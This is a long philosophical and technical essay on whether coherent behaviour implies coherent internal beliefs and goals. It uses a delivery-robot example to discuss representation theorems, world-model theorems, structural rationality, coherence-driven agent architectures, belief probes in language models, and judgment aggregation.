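Da Costa and colleagues show that the standard form of active inference guarantees the best action only when the agent looks one step ahead, because it compares fixed sequences of actions. Suppose a robot can take the high street for a reward of 0.7 or drive to the river. Half the time the bridge is open, and the other half it is closed and a ferry runs instead. If the robot decides how to cross once it reaches the river, it can always cross and get a reward of 1. But "river, then bridge" and "river, then ferry" each work only half the time, so a robot that compares fixed sequences takes the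 high street.

A newer form, sophisticated inference, solves this by working backwards from the last step and assuming the agent will choose well in whatever state it reaches. As $\beta$ grows without limit, sophisticated inference becomes the standard method for solving the Bellman equation over any finite number of steps. But the proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect the world and, if it can't see the state, that it updates its beliefs exactly. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent that saves computation by updating approximately will maximise expected reward.

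## Whether coherent behaviour implies coherent internal states

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous list that its programmers wrote in advance. The machine talks sensibly, but Block argued that it has no intelligence of its own. Our delivery robot would be similar if it followed a table of instructions and stored no probabilities.

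Suppose the robot makes thirty yes-or-no observations during a shift. A table with an entry for every possible sequence of observations so far would have about two billion entries. The robot's designers fill in each entry with the action a Bayesian reasoner would take, such as taking the high street after observing a barrier. The robot never needs to store the probability of 0.82 that Bayes's rule gives.

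We can still use an interpretation map to attribute beliefs to this robot. Its state is its place in the table, which records what it has observed, so we can assign each place the belief a Bayesian would hold after those observations. These beliefs satisfy the consistency equation exactly, but no part of the table represents the bridge. A technician could change the Bayesian reasoner's belief about the bridge by editing one number, and all its later choices would adjust. To get the same effect in the table, she would have to rewrite every entry where the bridge matters.

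### The same preferences with different beliefs

Even when an agent has beliefs, they may not be the ones its preferences suggest. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and believes that a certain plan would endanger her, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. His preferences satisfy the axioms, so a representation theorem assigns him his old beliefs and desires.

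Our robot could be in the same condition if it ranks its routes once and stores the ranking. Suppose a memory fault then raises the probability it assigns to the bridge being closed from 0.2 to 0.9. The stored ranking still puts the bridge first, so the robot's choices don't reveal the fault.

According to Meacham and Weisberg, the objection that no mind could be in Holmes's condition relies on an assumption, not part of the theorem, about how beliefs relate to preferences. Making the Reality Condition true by definition also creates a problem, because people who violate the axioms would then have no beliefs.

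Zynda rejects the Reality Condition for a different reason. Even if an agent's choices do follow from its beliefs, those beliefs may break the axioms of probability, provided that the agent also uses a different decision rule. Meacham and Weisberg give an example in which we replace each probability $p$ with

$$b = \frac{1}{1-p} - 2,$$

which is infinite when $p = 1$. A robot of this kind has a degree of belief of 3 that the bridge is open and −0.75 that it is closed. One number is above 1, the other is negative, and they don't add up to 1. But suppose the robot ranks its options by

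$$V = \sum_i \left(1 - \frac{1}{b_i + 2}\right) u_i.$$

The part in brackets turns 3 into 0.8 and −0.75 into 0.2. The robot therefore values the bridge at 0.8, as before, and prefers it to the high street. If it sees a barrier, it can change its degree of belief in a closed bridge to 3.5, which its decision rule treats as 0.82. Its choices will always match those of the robot with ordinary probabilities.

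*Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses whether such alternatives describe different psychologies or differ only in notation, so that 3 is just another way of writing 0.8. Zynda answers that the only real features of an agent's beliefs are those that all the alternatives share, such as which of two claims the agent considers more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that we could then never say that an agent thinks one claim *much* more likely than another, or that one agent is more confident than another.

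A robot's beliefs can be consistent even if it stores them as unusual numbers, since an interpretation can map 3 to a probability of 0.8. But we have to look inside the robot to find out whether it stores such numbers, because a lookup table could produce the same choices.

### Recovering a causal model from choices

If we know that an agent does well in many different situations, we can infer more about its internal states than from consistent preferences alone. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment with several variables, some of which it may not see. In their setup, we know the agent's utility function, and we change the environment in many ways, tell the agent about each change, and see how it responds.

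Levine illustrates the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments for an infection. The hidden variable is whether the infection is bacterial or viral. Treatment A cures only bacterial infections, treatment B cures only viral ones, and a cure has utility 1. We want to use the agent's choices to find $p$, the natural probability that the infection is bacterial.

We tell the agent that an experimenter has made the infection viral with probability $1-q$, and has otherwise left it alone. The infection is then bacterial with probability $qp$, so A is the better treatment if $qp$ is above one half. We slowly raise $q$ from 0 to 1, and the agent switches from B to A at 0.625. At that point the treatments must be equally good, so $0.625p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.8$. (If the agent never switches, $p$ is at most one half, and we can find it by adding bacterial infections instead.)

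We can find causes by repeating this with other variables held fixed. If $p$ is 0.8 when we vaccinate every patient and 0.6 when we vaccinate nobody, vaccination affects which infection people get. If $p$ is the same whether we cause or prevent fever in patients, fever doesn't affect which infection they get. We might not be able to learn this from medical records, because fever and bacterial infection could occur together whichever one caused the other.

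Richens and Everitt's theorem covers local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value, such as a constant or its opposite. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses by not following the best policy for the changed environment. If its regret is zero for every local intervention and every random mixture of them, its policies determine the causal structure and probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. If its regret is at most $\delta$, the policies determine an approximate model, which may leave out weak causal links. The model's errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small.

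The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions include finely balanced cases in which a variable changes how much an outcome varies but not its average, and so never affects the best decision. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change any of the variables that determine its utility, so it covers a system that labels medical images but not a robot that drives to a clinic. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

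### Recovering a model from success at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that act over many steps. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change.

The agent must pursue whatever goal we give it. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. In one example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to respond to how likely each plan is to work. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues consider agents whose chance of achieving any goal up to depth $n$ is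 at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

They prove that such an agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$ in the environment, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

To illustrate the method, suppose our robot has a 0.7 probability of reaching the top of a steep ramp each time it tries, and otherwise slides back. We ask it to try ten times and let it choose between two goals, reaching the top more than $r$ times or at most $r$ times. When $r$ is 6, the first goal has a 65 per cent chance of success, so a perfect agent pursues it. When $r$ is 7, the second goal has a 62 per cent chance, so the agent switches. From the switch alone, we can work out that the probability of climbing the ramp is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred attempts, the range would be about 0.01 wide.

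An imperfect agent's behaviour reveals less. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the robot may pursue either goal when $r$ is 6, because a 35 per cent chance of success is more than half of the best possible 65 per cent. Greater depth can compensate. For the ramp, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.065 for a perfect agent at depth 101, and the same error at depth 1,001 for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate.

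The theorem is of little use for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the maximum error at depth 101 is 0.0045 even for a perfect agent, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. We also learn no transition probabilities from an agent that is good only at immediate goals, because such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

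Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that broke its assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth $n$.

Unlike Savage's theorem, this result requires no axioms of rationality, and it recovers facts about the real environment but doesn't directly recover the agent's beliefs. To recover beliefs, Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The same method then returns that model, even if it is false, but this version assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

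### Reading beliefs into a regulator

*Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, 1970) proves a weaker result than its title states. As Richens and Everitt point out, the theorem shows only that at least one optimal regulator responds to each state in a fixed way, which could be the same response for every state.

The 2025 theorem of Virgo and colleagues uses interpretation maps to support a claim closer to Conant and Ashby's title. It concerns an agent and an environment that affect each other without any randomness. An observer chooses a good set $G$, which contains the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set $R$ with three properties:

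- $R$ contains at least one combination of states.
- Every combination in $R$ is also in $G$.
- If the agent and environment are in $R$ at one step, they are in $R$ at the next.

Beliefs here are sets of possibilities without probabilities. When the agent is in state $x$, we read it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that occur with $x$ in $R$:

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\}.$$

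These beliefs are consistent if, after each action and sensor reading, the agent's new belief includes every possibility that the old belief and the reading leave open. The new belief may include other possibilities too, so the agent may forget things.

One of the paper's examples is a thermostat that should keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. After each step, the thermostat turns the heater off if the room is at 22 degrees or more, and on otherwise. We can let $R$ pair "on" with 19, 20 and 21 degrees, and "off" with 22, 23, 24 and 25. Under the definition, the thermostat in the "on" state then believes that the room is between 19 and 21 degrees.

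After one more step of heating, the room is at 20, 21 or 22 degrees. If the sensor reads below 22, only 20 and 21 remain possible. The thermostat stays in the "on" state, which stands for 19, 20 or 21. This state loses the information that 19 is impossible, but it still includes both possible temperatures. If the sensor reads 22 or more, the thermostat moves to the "off" state, which includes 22. Updates from the "off" state work the same way.

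Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if we can read it in this way as having consistent beliefs about its environment and believing that its goal is satisfied. The proof is short because the beliefs are $R$ written another way. Unlike the related result by Baltieri and colleagues, the theorem doesn't require the agent to observe everything it controls.

The theorem covers trivial beliefs, like the doorstop's. At the other extreme, it also covers Virgo and colleagues' example of a detective who gathers clues and rules out suspects, and whose beliefs change to reflect what the detective knows about the case.

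### Whether a lookup table contains a model

"Contains a model" means something different in each theorem:

| Theorem | What the agent must do | What we can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Achieve low regret under many interventions, with a known utility | Calculate a causal model from its policy |
| Richens and colleagues | Succeed at goals with many steps | Calculate the transition probabilities from its policy |
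| Virgo and colleagues | Keep itself and its environment in the good set | Attribute consistent beliefs to its states |

None of the theorems shows that the agent stores the model as a separate part or uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues state this limit, and Levine makes a similar point about the causal theorem.

A lookup table can meet the conditions of all three theorems, because they don't restrict how an agent produces its actions. Suppose the robot follows a table that lists an action for every history and goal, and these actions succeed about as often as possible. We could look up its action for each version of the ramp goal, find where the action changes, and use that to estimate the probability of reaching the top. The table therefore contains a model in Richens and colleagues' sense, even though none of its entries is a probability.

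The theorems show that a competent policy carries information about its environment. In a lookup table, that information came from the designers who filled in the table. The theorems don't refute the lookup-table objection, which concerns how the agent organises the information and whether any of its states work as beliefs.

The size of such a lookup table gives us some reason to expect real agents to have more internal structure than a table. In an environment with 20 states, we could ask an agent to visit about ten trillion sequences of ten states, before counting different histories or choices between sequences. A neural network can't store a separate answer for each, so it has to reuse what it has learned. A stored model of the environment is one efficient way to do that, though there may be others.

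Researchers can test whether a network uses a world model by changing its internal states and observing how its output changes. Richens and Everitt describe work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's activations encoded the state of the board, whereas a table of move sequences would contain no such encoding. When the researchers altered the encoding, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training.

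### Consistent beliefs without coherent preferences or success

Consistent beliefs don't guarantee coherent preferences. A robot that can reach any destination we give it may still have cyclic preferences when we let it choose the destination.

Coherent beliefs and coherent preferences don't always fit together. Meacham and Weisberg describe a man, Jones, who prefers to pour a glass of fine whisky down the sink even though drinking it has the highest expected utility for him. His preferences may be coherent, since someone who disapproves of drink could have the same ones, but his own beliefs and desires don't support them.

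An agent can also have an accurate model but plan badly. Richens and colleagues' method may then fail to recover the model from the agent's behaviour, although researchers might still find it in the agent's activations.

Under Virgo and colleagues' definitions, an agent's beliefs are consistent only if the agent and environment never leave $R$ once they are in it. Success also requires $R$ to lie inside the good set. Suppose we now want our thermostat to keep the room between 23 and 25 degrees but don't change how it works. Its beliefs are still consistent, and even true. But a room that starts anywhere in that range cools to 21 degrees and then alternates between 21 and 22.

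## Coherence among beliefs, intentions and goals as a condition of agency

Some accounts of agency are realist about representation, meaning that they treat beliefs and goals as real states inside a system, which we could in principle find and change. If realists are right, a robot that stores two conflicting goals, or a plan it has no means of carrying out, still has those goals or that plan, and whether its states fit together is a separate question.

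### Requirements on combinations of attitudes

Broome and other philosophers study this kind of fit under the name of structural rationality. Three requirements come up most often:

- Do not hold contradictory beliefs.
- If you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, intend the means.
- If you believe that you ought to do something, intend to do it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) contrasts coherence with substantive rationality, which means responding well to reasons. To judge whether someone should go to medical school, we need to know her chances and her tastes. But if she intends to go, believes she must take the entrance exam, and doesn't intend to take it, we can tell something is wrong without knowing either.

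Beliefs, intentions and goals can clash even if each is reasonable on its own. Suppose you have good enough reasons to go to the supermarket today, but equally good reasons to stay at home. To get there, you must get on your bike now. It is reasonable to intend to go, and it is reasonable not to intend to get on your bike, but it is irrational to combine the two.

Philosophers disagree about the form of these requirements. Consider Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. Write $B$ for her belief that she ought to do this, $I$ for the intention to do it, and $R$ for "rationality requires". The third requirement then has two readings:

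$$\text{narrow scope: } B \rightarrow R(I) \qquad\qquad \text{wide scope: } R(B \rightarrow I)$$

On the narrow reading, Ava's belief requires her to intend to kill everyone. On the wide reading, she can also comply by dropping the belief. Defenders of the wide reading see nothing irrational in this. Their opponents reply that it is odd to give up a moral judgement merely because one doesn't intend to act on it. Both readings rule out the same combination of states, so we don't have to choose between them to decide whether an agent is coherent, only to decide how an incoherent agent should become coherent.

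Even the requirement of consistent beliefs has apparent exceptions. An author may believe each of the hundred claims in her book and also believe that at least one of them is false. These beliefs can't all be true, but they seem reasonable. If she gives each claim a probability of 0.99 and the claims are independent, the probability that they are all true is only 0.37. Her probabilities are coherent even though her all-or-nothing beliefs are inconsistent.

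### A general test

Coherence requirements are so varied that it is hard to say what they have in common. One suggestion is that incoherent states expose an agent to money pumps or Dutch books. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there is no obvious way to exploit someone who merely fails to intend what she thinks she ought to do. Broome says he can't describe a general method for identifying the requirements and has to rely largely on intuition.

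Worsnip, in *What is (in)coherence?*, proposes a general account. A set of attitudes is incoherent if part of what it is to have those attitudes is to be disposed to give up at least one of them under "full transparency", which means that the agent consciously knows it has them all. (The lack of an attitude, such as an intention, counts as an attitude here.)

Suppose you intend to tell a friend that her partner is cheating on her, and you believe that you can do so only by calling her today. You might still never form an intention to call, if you avoid thinking about the intention and the belief at the same time. But if you said, "I intend to tell her, I can only do it by calling today, and I have no intention of calling," it would sound like a joke. Worsnip explains this by arguing that someone who could calmly go on like this would only wish to tell the friend, not intend to.

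The same account covers cyclic preferences. A philosopher might prefer working on an article to volunteering, volunteering to watching television, and watching television to working on the article, as long as he compares only two of them at a time. Once he considers all three together, he will feel pressure to change something.

People sometimes knowingly fail to intend what they believe they ought to do. Worsnip therefore allows incoherence to come in degrees, depending on how strongly people are disposed to revise the attitudes involved. He has since claimed only that this disposition is a test for incoherence, rather than a definition of it.

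*What (in)coherence is not* (2022) objects that the original account can't assess every combination of attitudes, and that it implies a single attitude can be enough to make an agent incoherent. The account is also hard to apply to machines, because full transparency involves conscious belief. For a robot, we would need a substitute, such as a process that reads all the relevant records together.

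If Worsnip is right, realists can't completely separate coherence from having beliefs and intentions. Suppose the delivery robot's memory contains the goal of delivering a parcel by noon and the information that it must leave now, but no instruction to leave. The robot is incoherent if it would correct this after comparing the records. If nothing in its software would lead to a correction, the stored goal isn't an intention. An agent can therefore be incoherent, but it must have some tendency to become coherent.

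### Plans

The preference axioms don't cover intentions. A robot could rank every lottery as they require and still plan to deliver a parcel without planning to load it. Structural rationality, in turn, constrains graded trade-offs very little. It doesn't determine how much battery a robot may use to save a minute, or how its attitude to a gamble should change when we mix the gamble with something else. The two overlap where philosophers count cyclic preferences or incoherent probabilities as structurally irrational.

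Michael Bratman put intentions at the centre of his account of agency in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intentions play an irreplaceable role in practical reasoning and long-term planning, and must meet stricter standards than desires. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) gives the example of an agent that wants both to eat chocolate and to stick to a diet, and forms an intention by selecting between them.

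Bratman requires an agent's plans to be consistent with each other and with its beliefs, so that it could carry out all of them if its beliefs were true. The plans can leave details open, but the agent must decide how to carry them out before it is too late to do so. A delivery robot may want to be at both the clinic and the depot at noon, but it can't coherently plan to be at both.

Intentions can also create requirements where preferences create none. Suppose the robot is indifferent between the high street and the towpath, so its preferences allow either route. Once it has planned to take the high street and booked a slot there, it should prepare for that route. If it prepares for the towpath without changing its plan, it will waste the slot.

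### Maximising coherence

Software engineers have developed Bratman's ideas into the belief-desire-intention architecture, a design for agents that store these three kinds of state. Such an agent typically picks a desire to pursue and then looks for a plan. Joseph, Sierra and Schorlemmer, in *A Coherence-Driven approach to Action Selection*, object that the agent may not discover until the planning stage that the desire conflicts with its other intentions. Their agent instead selects beliefs, desires and intentions together, using the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of coherence.

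The agent represents its states as points in a network. A link between two states has a weight $\zeta$ between −1 and 1, which is positive if they support each other and negative if they conflict. The agent then divides the states into an accepted set $A$ and a rejected set. This satisfies a positive link if both states are in the same set, and a negative link if they are in different sets. The score of the division is

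$$\sigma(A) = \frac{\text{sum of } |\zeta| \text{ over the satisfied links}}{\text{total number of links}}.$$

The coherence of the network is the highest score any division achieves. The agent uses a division with this score and performs the accepted intention with the highest grade.

Suppose our robot's desire to arrive soon has a link of 0.8 to an intention to take the bridge and 0.5 to an intention to take the high street. The two intentions conflict, with a link of −1 between them.

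| Accepted | Rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive soon, bridge | High street | (0.8 + 1) / 3 = 0.60 |
| Arrive soon, high street | Bridge | (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.50 |
| All three | None | (0.8 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.43 |

The robot takes the bridge. (Swapping the accepted and rejected sets never changes the score, so Joseph and colleagues add further criteria, such as preferring the larger set.)

Now suppose the robot also has a belief that the bridge is closed, which is linked to the intention to take the bridge with a weight of −0.9. The sensible response is to keep both the desire and the belief and take the high street, which scores (0.5 + 1 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.60. But the robot scores 0.675 if it accepts the intention to take the bridge and the desire to arrive soon, and rejects the belief that the bridge is closed. It gets the same score if it accepts the belief and the intention to take the high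 street, and rejects the desire to arrive soon.

This happens because the rule treats all links between beliefs, desires and intentions alike. The robot can therefore remove a conflict either by changing its plans or by changing its beliefs to suit them. Joseph and colleagues accept that an agent may discard beliefs that contradict its decisions, and compare this to the way people justify their choices after making them. Even if people do reason this way, a robot heading towards a barrier should change its plans rather than its beliefs.

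The result improves if the weights respond to beliefs. Suppose the link between arriving soon and the bridge drops from 0.8 to 0.2 when the agent believes there is a closure. The sensible response then has the highest score. Some of the weights in Joseph and colleagues' own example change like this. Their simulated robot can either move, which earns points, or plug itself in to recharge. It keeps moving until its need for energy reaches 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then recharges.

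The robot's coherence is 0.65 when its battery is full and 0.98 when it is empty. With a full battery, the robot has to reject some of its states because moving conflicts with plugging in. With an empty battery, this conflict disappears. A high score therefore means that the robot's states are consistent with each other, not that the robot is well placed to achieve its goals.

Finding the best division is computationally hard for large networks, so the robot uses an approximation. In *Coherence-Based Computational Agency* (2011), Joseph tested players of this type against people in a grid environment and reported that they performed as well as the people.

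The rule scores an agent's states at a single moment. Joseph and colleagues point out that when two divisions have similar scores, a little new information can make the agent switch abruptly from one to the other. A robot could therefore maximise its coherence at every moment and still keep turning back on its way to the clinic.

### Shea's argument

That robot lacks unity of purpose. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that realists have largely overlooked this requirement. We can reconstruct his argument as follows:

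1. Behaviour-based accounts attribute goals to a system when its behaviour has a suitable pattern. Behaviour that constantly undermined itself wouldn't have such a pattern, so these accounts build in some coherence.
2. Realist accounts attribute goals on the basis of internal representations and how the system processes them. A system can have such representations even if they lead it to undermine itself, so these accounts don't build in coherence.
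3. Agents characteristically have mechanisms that make their goals and actions cohere, and they do show some coherence.
4. As the mechanisms for choosing actions become more complex, the danger grows that one action will undo another. A system that doesn't trade its goals off in a stable way will have trouble achieving any of them.
5. Realist accounts of agency should therefore include mechanisms for consistency and unity of purpose. The more sophisticated these mechanisms are, the more of an agent the system is in this respect.

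The conclusion concerns one dimension of agency among several, so a system with poor coherence mechanisms could still be an agent to some degree. Shea adds that engineers who want to build agents will have to provide these mechanisms through the system's design or training. Howard's suggestion that a robot commit to a plan for several steps is a simple example.

The first premise is true of the intentional stance. It is less clearly true of behavioural tests that allow agents to switch goals, because even the robot that keeps turning back could qualify as an agent under such a test. How much coherence the test requires depends on which goals and goal changes it allows.

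The step from the third and fourth premises to the conclusion is also open to question. The premises show that complex agents need mechanisms for balancing their goals to succeed. Someone could accept this and say that these mechanisms make a system a more effective agent, rather than more of an agent. Shea's best reply is probably that we treat other abilities, such as planning, as part of agency for much the same reason.

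### Can unity of purpose be made exact?

Although Shea deliberately keeps "coherence" loose, we can make part of his idea exact by adapting the definition of a dominated strategy. Let $g_i(c)$ measure how far a course of action $c$ advances the agent's goal $i$. Then $c$ is self-undermining if the agent could have taken another course $c'$ such that

$$g_i(c') \ge g_i(c) \text{ for every goal } i, \quad\text{and}\quad g_i(c') > g_i(c) \text{ for at least one.}$$

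Suppose our robot wants to save both time and battery charge. On one street it uses 6 per cent of its charge to save two minutes. On the next, it takes five extra minutes to save 2 per cent. If it had made the opposite choice each time, it would have arrived three minutes earlier with 4 per cent more charge. Its choices therefore worked against its own goals, however much charge it considers a minute to be worth.

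This definition allows the exchange rate to vary. A robot may reasonably value its charge more when the battery is low, provided that its choices don't leave it worse off on both counts.

The result still depends on several choices:

- **The list of goals.** If we add a goal of varying its behaviour, the robot's two choices may no longer undermine each other. Realists have an advantage here, because they can try to find the goals inside the system instead of choosing a list that fits its behaviour.
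- **The period.** Two trips may each be efficient when we consider them separately, although the second undoes the first.
- **Mistakes.** A robot with a bad map may do worse on every goal without any conflict between its goals. To exclude such cases, we should count only alternatives that were better according to the agent's own beliefs.

The definition covers only what the agent does, whereas Shea's proposed dimension concerns the mechanisms that produce its behaviour. A thermostat has unity of purpose without any mechanism for achieving that unity, because it has no goals besides controlling the room's temperature. To measure sophistication, we would also need to know how many conflicting goals a system can handle, and in how wide a range of situations. Shea's argument includes no method for combining these into one number.

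### Accounts that don't list coherence

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency along five dimensions, none of which is coherence:

- goal-directedness, which at its lowest level means that attributing goals to a system helps us to predict, understand or control its behaviour;
- autonomy, or functioning without someone else's intervention;
- efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else's help;
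- planning over long periods;
- intentionality, or acting for reasons.

These dimensions involve some coherence. The minimal kind of goal-directedness follows Dennett, so it requires a pattern in behaviour. Dung also suggests recognising long-term planning by checking whether a system achieves its goals over long periods at the expense of less important short-term ones. The robot that keeps turning back would fail this check.

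Dung defines planning by how far ahead a system can plan, which is different from unity of purpose. A robot might plan every detail of a week-long trip, then drop that plan for an equally detailed one to go the other way. Dung thinks a good account of agency should be informative about how agents differ. By that standard, there is a case for adding coherence as a sixth dimension, since two systems with the same abilities to plan and act could differ greatly in how well they balance their goals.

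In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) also sets no separate coherence condition. He defines an intentional agent as an entity that can act in a goal-directed way, based on states such as beliefs and desires. He is a realist about these states, and treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that they exist, not as what makes them exist. On this view, incoherent behaviour can be a reason to doubt that a system has beliefs and desires, even though coherence is not part of the definition of an agent.

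The most obvious objection to any strict coherence condition is that people don't meet it. They break resolutions, hold contradictory beliefs and work against their own goals, yet they are still our best examples of agents. Shea himself calls substantial incoherence normal in human action. A bacterium, with far fewer goals, probably undermines itself less often than a person does, so ranking agents by how coherent their behaviour is might put the bacterium first.

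Shea's proposal avoids this result because it ranks mechanisms. People have many ways to notice and settle conflicts between their goals, though they often fail to use them. Worsnip can also accept human incoherence, since he requires only a disposition to revise attitudes when they are fully transparent, and much of the time they aren't. The objection therefore counts against requiring perfect coherence for agency, but not against these weaker requirements.

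### Beliefs in language models

Language models often give inconsistent answers when users reword a question. List considers the objection that their outputs therefore don't reflect stable beliefs, and replies that a model could still have beliefs because an accurate picture of the world may help it predict text. Whether a model has beliefs is largely an empirical question, so researchers need a standard for identifying them.

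Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for calling a representation inside a language model a belief. All of them come in degrees:

- **Accuracy:** the representation is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it comes close to obeying logic or the probability axioms, and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
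- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

To read such a representation, researchers often train a probe, a separate and usually much smaller model that takes the language model's internal activations and outputs what the language model supposedly believes. The probe serves the same purpose as an interpretation map and raises the same worry that we may be reading beliefs into a system.

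Coherence is partly a check on the probe. If a probe indicates that a model believes the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also indicate that the model believes the dog is to the left of the cup. Researchers can run such checks without knowing whether the beliefs are true. For example, a model shouldn't be confident both that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd, even though nobody knows which it is.

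This standard is hard to meet. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained to tell true statements from false ones. The training data contained sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but none with "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences about common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer and training method. The probes had apparently detected a feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

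Coherence is also too weak to identify beliefs by itself. The claims that would be true in another possible world, such as one where Paris is in Spain, are perfectly consistent with one another, so a probe could pass every test of coherence while tracking what is true in that world. It therefore also matters whether the representation is accurate and whether the model uses it. Researchers test for use by changing the representation and checking whether the model's behavior changes. For example, if they make a model represent "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, it should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain.

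Some philosophers, including Donald Davidson and David Lewis, hold that a system must be fairly coherent to have any beliefs at all. Herrmann and Levinstein give coherence a similar role, but for partly practical reasons. If a model's supposed beliefs changed with every rephrasing, attributing them to it wouldn't help us understand or predict what it does.

Herrmann and Levinstein's standard applies to beliefs at a single time, whereas the consistency equation of Virgo and colleagues concerns how beliefs change with new inputs. Herrmann and Levinstein leave out requirements on such change because philosophers disagree about whether there are any, and because researchers didn't yet have good methods for comparing a model's beliefs at different times. A language model could therefore meet their standard at both the beginning and the end of a conversation, even if nothing in the conversation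 supported the change in its beliefs.

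## Agents made of parts with different preferences

Engineers often build an agent from modules with their own beliefs or goals, and companies and committees consist of people with their own. We can ask whether such an agent is coherent as a whole and whether each of its parts is, and the answers can differ.

### Majority votes on connected questions

Suppose our delivery robot has three modules that vote on whether the bridge is closed. The camera module detects a barrier and takes any barrier to mean that the bridge is closed, so it votes "closed". The map module also registers the barrier but lists it as scaffolding, so it votes "open". The traffic module takes any barrier to mean that the bridge is closed, but it registers no barrier, so it votes "open".

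| | There is a barrier | If there is a barrier, the bridge is closed | The bridge is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Map | Yes | No | No |
| Traffic | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each module's answers are consistent. But the majority accepts the first two claims and rejects the third, which follows from them.

This problem is known as the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates it with three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Two of them think the danger is serious, two think the guard would work, and two think they can afford it. But each employee rejects one of these claims, so all three vote against buying the guard. The votes can also take place at different times. A political party might vote for lower taxes in January and higher defence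 spending in June, then vote in September against the cuts elsewhere that would pay for them.

List and Pettit prove that no rule for combining judgments can always produce a complete, consistent set that includes everything that follows from it, if the rule also meets three conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments (universal domain).
- It ignores who made which judgment (anonymity).
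- It decides every proposition in the same way, using only the members' judgments on that proposition (systematicity).

The theorem applies to any group of two or more members that judges two independent propositions, their conjunction, and the negation of that conjunction. This includes our robot, because "if there is a barrier, the bridge is closed" is equivalent to "it is not true that there is a barrier and the bridge is open".

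A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the requirements, such as systematicity, which it can do by voting only on certain premises and accepting whatever follows. If the robot's modules vote on the first two claims in the table, the robot concludes that the bridge is closed. If they vote on the first and third, it concludes that a barrier doesn't mean closure. If they vote on the second and third, it concludes that there is no barrier. These conclusions match the views of the camera, map and traffic modules respectively, so choosing the premises amounts to choosing which module to follow.

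The robot could also give up anonymity and always follow the camera module. It would then be consistent even if the other two modules contradicted themselves. Or it could give up completeness and accept only what all three modules accept, which would leave it with no view on any of the three claims. List and Pettit think a group that requires unanimity would rarely get anything done.

Majority voting can also turn consistent individual preferences into a cycle, as it did with the three members of Bales's company board. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a general impossibility theorem for combining rankings. A companion paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared*, points out that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply straightforwardly to judgments about connected propositions.

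### Utility functions that must all agree

Requiring unanimity avoids cycles of preference but again gives up completeness. For example, the robot might have one utility function for speed and another for saving charge, and rank one option above another only if at least one function ranks it higher and neither ranks it lower.

| Route | Speed | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 | 2 |
| Bridge with a short detour | 9 | 1 |
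| High street | 5 | 5 |
| Towpath | 2 | 10 |

The robot prefers the bridge to the bridge with a detour, but can't rank either against the towpath. This is the same pattern as the egg, the egg minus a dollar, and the album. No single utility function represents these preferences, because treating the missing rankings as ties would give the bridge and the bridge with a detour the same utility.

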